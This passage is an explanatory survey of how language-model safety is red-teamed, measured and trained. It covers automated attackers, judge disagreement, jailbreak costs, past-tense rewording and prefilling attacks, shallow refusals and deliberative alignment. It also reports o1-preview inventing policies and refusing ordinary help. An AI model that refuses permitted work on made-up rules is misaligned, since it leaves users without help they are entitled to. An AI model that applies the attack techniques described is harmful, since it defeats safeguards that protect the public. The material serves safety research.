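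Training made the defender much safer and hardly changed its scores for knowledge and reasoning. The researchers conclude that it stayed willing to answer harmless requests, which is a generous reading of the WildJailbreak result. After training against the larger attacker, the defender refused about one in nine harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from fewer than one in a hundred. The drop on XSTest may be noise, since repeated training runs varied by about as much. Training against the larger attacker therefore seems to have brought extra safety but also some extra over-refusal.

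The defender improved least on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this was because their attacker had settled on a few ways of framing its requests, so the defender got little training against others. They tried two remedies that keep the attacker's choice of individual tokens more random. One helped slightly and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged, perhaps because an attacker can vary its wording without changing its strategy.

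Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this narrowing in three training runs with a different defender. By the end, attacks with the same goal had lost 37% to 39% of their variety, measured by differences in meaning. The attacker's first attempt succeeded on almost none of the test goals at the start and on 58% to 85% at the end. Fictional and hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. In two of the runs variety rose before it fell, so a short experiment could have failed to show the loss. The size of the loss is less certain, because attacks grew longer during training and Tava ended the runs early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing results that already pointed to a loss. A comparison that roughly allows for length puts the loss at about 30%.

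*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained against a varied population of defenders, to avoid overfitting to one opponent. The company used the attacker, also called GPT-Red, in training GPT-5.6. On prompt-injection scenarios from a 2025 competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. Prompt injections hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent does something its user never asked for. The result shows that automated attackers can beat people at a well-defined task, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so at drawing out hate speech or dangerous advice in conversation.

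### What people and machines each find

Machines can produce far more attacks than people can. Tava's three runs each used one graphics processor and together produced 110,592 training attacks, almost three times as many as Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers wrote in 2022. Automation can still take a lot of computing power. Training GPT-Red used about as much as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

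It is hard to say whether people or programs are better at finding weaknesses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that people in open contests range from experts to beginners, so their average result understates what a skilled attacker can do. Counting attempts can understate what a program can do, because it may make thousands more attempts than a person and still find a weakness sooner.

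Human testers and attacking models also try different questions. In DeepMind's 2022 experiment, 37 of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies never appeared in a large set of conversations by paid human testers. Those testers relied more on provocation, with 36% of their opening questions offensive themselves, compared with at most 19% for the models trained to attack. This suggests that attacking models may be better at finding failures triggered by ordinary questions, at least in a chatbot with as little safety training as the one tested.

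In automated red-teaming, people still choose what the attacker looks for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then reports an experiment using the instructions from five real exercises. The researchers rewrote these instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, gave each version to the same attacker, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm, though these two differences may have other causes because there were only five original sets of instructions. The experiment supports the researchers' broader point that coverage is "a design decision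 rather than a discovery".

### Harms the judge doesn't recognise

Testing is also limited by what the classifier judging the replies can detect. Perez and colleagues warned that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation, and their own experiment shows how much one classifier can miss. After checking the half-million replies for offensiveness, they searched them again for passages of 13 or more consecutive words from the training data. They found 1,709, including some from a private individual's blog. In a separate test with questions about phone numbers, the chatbot sometimes gave out a suicide helpline's number in the wrong context. The offensiveness classifier would have missed this error because a phone number is not offensive.

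A judge's rubric can cover only harms that someone has already thought of, and training the attacker can make other harms even harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives confident but dangerous medical advice, and the judge scores only abusive language. An attacker that elicits this advice gets no reward, so training pushes it towards eliciting insults instead. The developer then sees no medical failures in the results, just as if the chatbot had none.

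Some judges also reward the wrong response. In AdvGRPO, a refusal scores close to zero for harm, so the defender gets nearly the maximum reward for refusing any message in the adversarial set. If a message about self-harm in that set read like one from a person in distress, the defender would get the same reward for refusing to help.

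## How successes are counted

Red teams usually condense a judge's verdicts into one number, the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts the judge counts as successful / all attempts

If the judge finds harmful output in 26 of 520 attempts, the success rate is 5%. That rate depends on the chatbot, but also on what the judge counts as harm, how many tries the attacker gets at each request, and which requests the testers chose.

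### Eight judges, the same answers

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the classification to the model used as a judge.

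Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having eight judges score the same answers. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a collection that many researchers reuse, to two small Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. An attack called GCG added a computed string of characters to each request. The first author then read all 1,040 answers and labelled each a success or a failure.

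One of the judges counted an answer as a success if it contained none of 37 listed refusal phrases. Three were classifiers, and the other four used the language model GPT-4o, each with different instructions.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Human-labelled successes missed (of 48) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
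| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria for harm | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The eight judges agreed on most answers because most were clear failures. All eight rejected 918 answers. They split on 112, including 39 of the 48 that the human reader had labelled as successes.

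Two of the judges gave opposite results on which model was weaker. The HarmBench classifier found more successes against Llama 2, while OpenAI Moderation found more against Llama 3. The human labels show little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which assesses the answer without the request, flagged 32 Llama 3 answers that were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The reversal is a little less certain than it looks, because the HarmBench classifier's gap was about 13 answers and was not statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

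Even with one judge, the success rate depends on the cutoff. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%. Counting only a score of 5, as some published papers do, gave 1.3%.

Large differences remained when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that disables refusals inside the model, and its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the judge. A three-point gap between two models is much less reliable.

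The human labels are also imperfect. One person assigned them all, using a rule written after a trial run. For weapons or hacking, an answer that offered steps counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work. Fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke was labelled a failed attack. Another reader might set different criteria. The requests were all in English, and the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the disagreement may differ for current chatbots. The reasons for it, such as a classifier with no category for misinformation, don't depend on the model's age.

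### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are invalid. They say two rates can be compared fairly only if both estimate the same thing and each measures it accurately.

A judge that makes different mistakes on different chatbots breaks the second condition. If α is the true success rate against a chatbot, then on average:

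measured rate = (share of successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. With the first chatbot, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the measured success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. With the second, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second chatbot looks much worse although the two are equally safe, and checking the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each chatbot and each kind of attack.

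The list of requests can also make the success rate a poor measure of safety. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, the researchers had written 160 "harmful" requests based on companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these requests succeeded without any attack. Some were harmless, such as a question about tips for using adult dating apps. For the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

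In the most striking example from Chouldechova and colleagues, one attack got far more tries than the other. A published paper reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for GCG. GCG got one answer per request, while the new attack drew eight answers at each of 49 settings of the model, 392 in all, and a classifier picked the most promising one for the judge. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

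### One try or a hundred

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 392 tries it is 98%. Such an attack can therefore earn a nearly perfect score if the researchers allow enough attempts and count only the best one.

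Repeating a request is a surprisingly strong attack for the same reason. Chouldechova and colleagues put the 160 requests to a Llama 2 model with no disguise, sampling 50 answers to each with the randomness turned up. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries, and most had scored below 60%. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed. Still, a researcher who has 50 tries at each request should at least show that a new jailbreak works better than making the undisguised request 50 times.

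The formula is only a rough guide when some requests are more likely to work than others. Suppose one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is again 1% for one try, but it is still 1% after 100 tries at each request. Real lists fall between this case and the one where every request has the same chance. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of a model's word choice, the average rate for a single try mostly stayed at about 20%, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance.

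Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, and one who loses the account after five refusals will do worse. Testers therefore can't reliably calculate the success rate over a hundred attempts from the average for a single attempt. They have to run the repeated attempts, or at least measure how the chance of success varies between requests.

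### From a small test to millions of users

A popular chatbot answers far more messages than any developer can test, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still happen every day. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much confidence a test with no failures justifies.

On a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a chatbot that fails on 1% of such prompts has only about a 0.5% chance of a clean result, meaning no failures, while one that fails on 0.1% has a 59% chance. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur measures this by how far the result should shift our belief towards a failure rate half as high. A clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14 when the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 when it is between 0.1% and 0.05%. For failures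 rarer than about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not double the odds.

These figures assume a fixed set of independent prompts, but a skilled attacker can provide far more evidence per attempt. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, so a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the campaign broke 90% of both, a failure would leave those odds unchanged.

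Another approach is to extract more information from each test question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each request produces a harmful answer, even when every answer in the test was harmless. If the n requests that users send have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

P(at least one harmful answer) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

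A million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance give about 63% again. In practice the chances are very uneven, and much of the risk often comes from a few requests. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how high the worst probability will climb as the number of requests grows:

1. They measure the probability p for each request in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
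2. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to show how the top score rises with the logarithm of the number of requests.
3. They extend the line to the number of requests expected in use, then turn the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In the main experiment, a language model wrote requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all the sizes tested. The forecast was too low, which would make a model look safer than it is, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

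An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten may be enough to decide whether a problem needs fixing before release, but it only roughly indicates how many people will encounter the problem. Most of these experiments also measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller test sampled answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword, and its results were similarly encouraging.

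The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, so applying the method to billions of messages means trusting the line well beyond the range they checked. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of requests as the testers. That assumption fails when people invent a new attack after release, and more testing on the old requests would not reveal the new attack.

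### The price of a jailbreak

Success rates don't measure how hard the attacker had to work. Testers have measured that effort in expert hours, vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, and money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measured effort in money for the leaderboard it launched in July 2026.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, searched for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each. The researchers collected 67 techniques, most adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

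FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. Attacks that worked on at least half went on to 24 more, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. An answer counted as a success only if an automated judge found that it complied, stuck to the attacker's goal and contained at least half of the harmful content listed in a rubric.

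| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 if one exists |

The $58 is simply what FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend by testing attacks in random order, dropping the weak ones early and stopping at the first reliable one:

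cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

This cost was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The dollar amounts depend heavily on how they are calculated, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

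The $14,000 figure, by contrast, is a minimum estimated from attacks that failed. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the success rate is below about three in 1,000, with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to try more than 330 before one works. FAR.AI estimated what those attempts would cost. The minimum depends on how much FAR.AI tested as well as on how strong the models are, and the true cost could be far higher. FAR.AI gave Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same minimum of about $14,000 for biology.

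FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Grok's weakest domain, cyber, at $24. It also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that drew harmful information "across every domain we tested". The second claim overstates the technical results. They count a jailbreak as universal if it meets the threshold in a single domain, and they include no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

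The leaderboard's costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. Five of the group's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automated judge had missed 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes, so it probably undercounted jailbreaks. Its errors are unlikely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT, because after a second review the red-teamers found no successes among 200 answers from earlier versions of those models.

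More seriously, FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers and can work better against strong defences. This helps explain why FAR.AI recorded zeros while GAO succeeded against ChatGPT and Claude, since GAO needed only one plan from each and could adjust its approach as it went.

FAR.AI also used its collection of techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which a developer meets if no known or easily discovered combination of these techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues designed the standard so that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies already use. Failing it is therefore strong evidence of neglect, but passing it shows only that a model resists this particular collection. The standard doesn't cover over-refusal, whereas the index in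 Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 44% chance of at least one success against Gemini and 13% against GPT. These percentages can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar figures, and they don't show whether one attack would work on most requests.

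Industry groups are trying to make such results easier to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a shared test and breaks down its results by attack type and hazard type. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. Under that scheme, a jailbreak that occasionally produces an insult would no longer count the same as one that reliably produces weapons advice.

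## Training a model to refuse

When a red team finds that a chatbot gives harmful answers, its developer can turn those conversations into training data. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, pairs each harmful request with a written refusal and adjusts the model's weights to reduce:

loss = −log P(refusal | request)

The loss is 4.6 when the model gives the refusal a probability of 1%, and 0.01 when it gives it 99%.

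Example refusals show the model one good answer to each request, but they carry no information about which of two other answers would be worse. Preference training supplies this. People or other models compare pairs of answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, and the developer fits a preference model to their choices so that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

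An answer that scores two points higher should win about 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write higher-scoring answers. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate preference model.

Developers can't write a refusal for every wording of every harmful request, so they rely on the model to decline requests that only resemble the ones in its training data. It usually does, but most jailbreaks exploit cases where it fails to.

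### Training against the worst attack

Adversarial training goes after those exceptions directly. The developer picks a set of attacks and trains the model on whichever of them works best at the time:

minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximum over a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request, A for the set of attacks, and a(x) for the request disguised by attack a. L is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to refuse. If three disguises of one request give losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3, training adjusts the weights to reduce the third. The search for the worst case then repeats, since the change in weights may have made another disguise more effective.

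If the worst loss falls to 0.01, the model refuses about 99% of the time or more under every attack in A, at least for the requests it trained on. The formula doesn't limit the loss under attacks outside A. Even inside A, the guarantee is unreliable in practice because the set is usually too large to check in full, so the developer depends on a search program that may miss the worst case.

Training a model to resist one attack can leave it open to a much simpler one. The developers of R2D2, a research model, trained it against GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a request. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested R2D2 and seven other models by having GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests in the past tense, with up to 20 attempts per request. R2D2 complied with 23% of the original requests and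 98% of the reworded ones. Under a stricter judge, the rate still rose from 21% to 56%.

Rewording harmful requests, with several tries at each, raised the attack success rate from 1% to 88% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A single rewording reached 57% on GPT-4o, so most of the increase there didn't come from the extra tries. GCG attack strings computed on another model worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 47% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Judged the same way, rewording worked on 65% of requests to GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion see this as a sign that developers can patch known attacks while new ones still get through.

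They also showed that this gap was easy to close. They retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of 394 reworded requests, mixed with ordinary conversations in different proportions, and tested it on harmful requests it had not seen:

| Share of refusals in the training data | Reworded requests that succeed | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
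| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The protection carried over to new requests in the same form, so the model had not just memorized a list of requests. But the first training mixture that stopped the attack completely also made the model refuse about one in five harmless requests on similar topics. The researchers think more training data would improve this trade-off. Developers still have to know about a rewording before they can train a model against it.

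### Why the gaps are there

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives: developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that makes these goals conflict. For example, if refusing a harmful request would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction, the model's training to follow instructions makes it less likely to refuse, even though its safety training should make it more likely to.

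Their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't cover. Pre-training includes far more kinds of text than any set of refusals. For instance, a model that has learned from the web to read an unusual text encoding may follow an encoded instruction that it would refuse in plain English.

The researchers tested these ideas by building attacks from them. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the developers had already trained against requests of this kind. One attack, based on competing objectives, restricted how the model could word its answer. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests under these rules and to none when the researchers reversed them, which is good evidence that the rules themselves caused the harmful answers.

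GPT-4 complied with 34% of the encoded requests, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read them. Role-play attacks showed the reverse pattern, with the best of them working on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% to GPT-4. These results therefore don't show that more capable models are easier or harder to attack overall.

Claude v1.3 is the clearest case of training against one abuse and leaving others open. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play. A role-play attack that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 worked on none of those to Claude. Claude also refused a harmless question in the same format, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse the format itself. Yet at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. The number of attempts only partly explains this, because one combination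 of simple techniques worked on 84% of requests by itself.

Wei and colleagues argue that bigger models and more data won't remove either problem. Competing objectives are built into what developers optimise. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it combined the preference score with a penalty for moving away from the original model and a term for continuing ordinary text well, so training traded safety off against the other two throughout. Mismatched generalisation may get worse with scale, because safety training must cover each new ability. They suggest "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter won't catch a harmful request written in an encoding it can't decode.

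They had no access to how OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends mismatched generalisation to compound attacks, on the theory that techniques a model resists one at a time may work when combined.

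The rewording result only partly fits mismatched generalisation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried putting the requests in the future tense, which should be about as unfamiliar, but this worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One possible reason is that safety training contains more harmful requests about hypothetical or future events. Another is that models treat questions about the past as history, and therefore as less dangerous. If the second explanation is right, the mistake comes from a sensible rule, since most questions about the past are about history. That would explain why training models out of the mistake led to so much over-refusal.

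### A refusal a few words deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the opening of a model's answers. Llama 2's chat version began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

To locate the effect of training, the researchers took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken model write a harmful answer to each. They fed these answers, one token at a time, to a safety-trained model and to the base model it came from. At each position k they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

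D(k) = sum over tokens v of P_trained(v) × log [ P_trained(v) / P_base(v) ]

Both probabilities depend on the request and on the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. D(k) is zero if the two models make identical predictions. In an invented example where the base model opens with a refusal 5% of the time and the trained model 95%, the divergence between them on whether to refuse is about 2.65. For Llama 2 and for Gemma, a Google model, D(k) was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer had started, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

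The reason this is dangerous follows from the product rule for probabilities:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest | first token)

Training can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability is 0.001, and the probability of the rest given the first token is 0.9. The model almost never gives the answer on its own, but anything that gets it past the first token leaves a 90% chance of the rest. Qi and colleagues confirmed this with Llama 2, which produced harmful output for none of their requests without an attack. The rate rose to 42% when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57% when they supplied 40.

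The opposite experiment used the Llama 2 base model, which has no safety training and gave harmful answers to 69% of requests. Starting its answers with a short refusal phrase cut the rate to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Ordinary text seldom follows a refusal with compliance, so a few opening words are enough to prevent most harmful answers.

Both standard training methods make this shortcut likely. People who write example answers don't begin with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what follows one.

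The proposed remedy is to train the model on those unnatural examples, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and trained Llama 2 to refuse them. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own original answers.

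| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the researchers' requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings, the researchers' requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The drop in the first two rows is the least informative because the training examples had the same form as the attack. The other rows are better evidence that the remedy addresses a shared cause, because the model wasn't trained on those attacks. But GCG still worked on nearly a fifth of requests. Helpfulness fell slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

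The shallowness of the training also helps explain why anyone with access to the weights can undo it with so little fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the original Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates to the weights. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. A modified fine-tuning procedure that held those tokens' probabilities close to their original values kept the final rate at 4.6%, against 88.9% with the usual procedure. A company can impose the modified procedure on customers who fine-tune a model through its service, but not on anyone who has downloaded the weights.

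Later work suggests that the depth of a refusal depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that presents the training examples in stages. On three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged version, so the gain extended past the opening of the response.

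In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted existing models' half-written answers by inserting the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn, then examined the model's internal state there. That state made harmful answers easy to tell from harmless ones, and easier the longer the answer had run. The same signal was much weaker in the ordinary tokens of the answer. Apparently a model's internal state can indicate that an answer is harmful while the model goes on writing it, so a safeguard that reads the signal could stop the answer partway through.

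### Reasoning about a written policy

All the methods so far leave the model to infer the rules from examples. A developer writes a policy about, say, advice on weapons, and uses it to decide which answers to reward, but the model never sees the policy. The model also has to commit to an answer from the first token. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method meant to address both problems. The company used it for its o-series reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

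OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt and has the model reason about a request and answer it, so people don't need to write any of the answers. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out the poor results. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that the model learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, with a judge that can read the policy, to improve the model's reasoning.

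In one published example, a user disguises a question about avoiding the police with a simple cipher. The o1 model decodes the message in its chain of thought, compares it with OpenAI's policy and refuses. Wei and colleagues had predicted that models would learn to read more ciphers and that safety training would lag behind. In this case, the model decodes the request before applying the policy, so the ability to read ciphers, which makes the attack possible, also helps the model refuse.

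The system card for o1, a report on safety tests that accompanies a model's release, compares it with GPT-4o. OpenAI (2024) gives these results:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests: safe answers | 99% | 100% |
| Harder harmful requests: safe answers | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations from real ChatGPT use: safe answers | 94.5% | 98% |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 94% |
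| Requests with images: safe answers | 99% | 96% |
| Requests with images: harmless ones answered | 48% | 96% |

o1 did substantially better than GPT-4o on the harder requests while refusing slightly fewer harmless ones. With images, it gave a few more unsafe answers but didn't have GPT-4o's severe over-refusal problem. OpenAI credits deliberative alignment, but o1 also differs from GPT-4o in other ways, including its general ability to reason, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

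Deliberation helped much less against rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's attack succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview, an early version of o1, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. Many of o1-preview's answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker, so the true improvement is probably larger than ten points. In summaries of its reasoning, the model often acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but then misapplied the policy and answered because the question was about the past.

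A model trained to reason about rules can also invent them. OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 of o1-preview's answers to artificial prompts, looking for deception. The monitor flagged 180, and in 91 the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In an example from o1, the model refused to help with a study plan for a university application because it reasoned that helping would be a form of cheating. Such cases were rare, at about one in a thousand answers, but these refusals are hard to predict from the written policy.

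*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that models trained this way still show some unsafe behaviour that traces back to the base model, and proposes a way of choosing among possible answers to reduce it.

### Refusals in the models of late 2026

Undisguised harmful requests now seldom succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests of single messages in 16 policy areas. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of the model's responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused none of the harmless requests. With the system prompt used on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, 99.53% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless, and it refused 0.34% of the harmless requests. The older trade-off between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones has therefore become small on tests of this kind.

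The instructions in the system prompt reduced harmful responses from about one in 19 with training alone to one in 200. A company that builds its own product on the model without adding safety instructions gets a rate closer to one in 19. Anthropic has relied on the system prompt in this way before. In June 2026 it found that its previous models had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it dealt with most of the problem by changing the prompt on claude.ai.

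Fable 5.1 also did slightly worse without a system prompt than Fable 5, which had scored 96.94%. Most of the shortfall against Claude Opus 5, another recent model, was in answers about illegal drugs. In those answers, Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, often as safety advice. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use, but they show that a model can begin an answer with a refusal and still give the information it was supposed to withhold.

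The familiar gaps are smaller but still exist. Anthropic's reviewers found the new model somewhat more susceptible than its predecessor to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called this an academic or historical exercise. Competing objectives would produce this behaviour, and the historical framing resembles the 2024 rewording result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor in November, so these results are for a recent model but not the newest.

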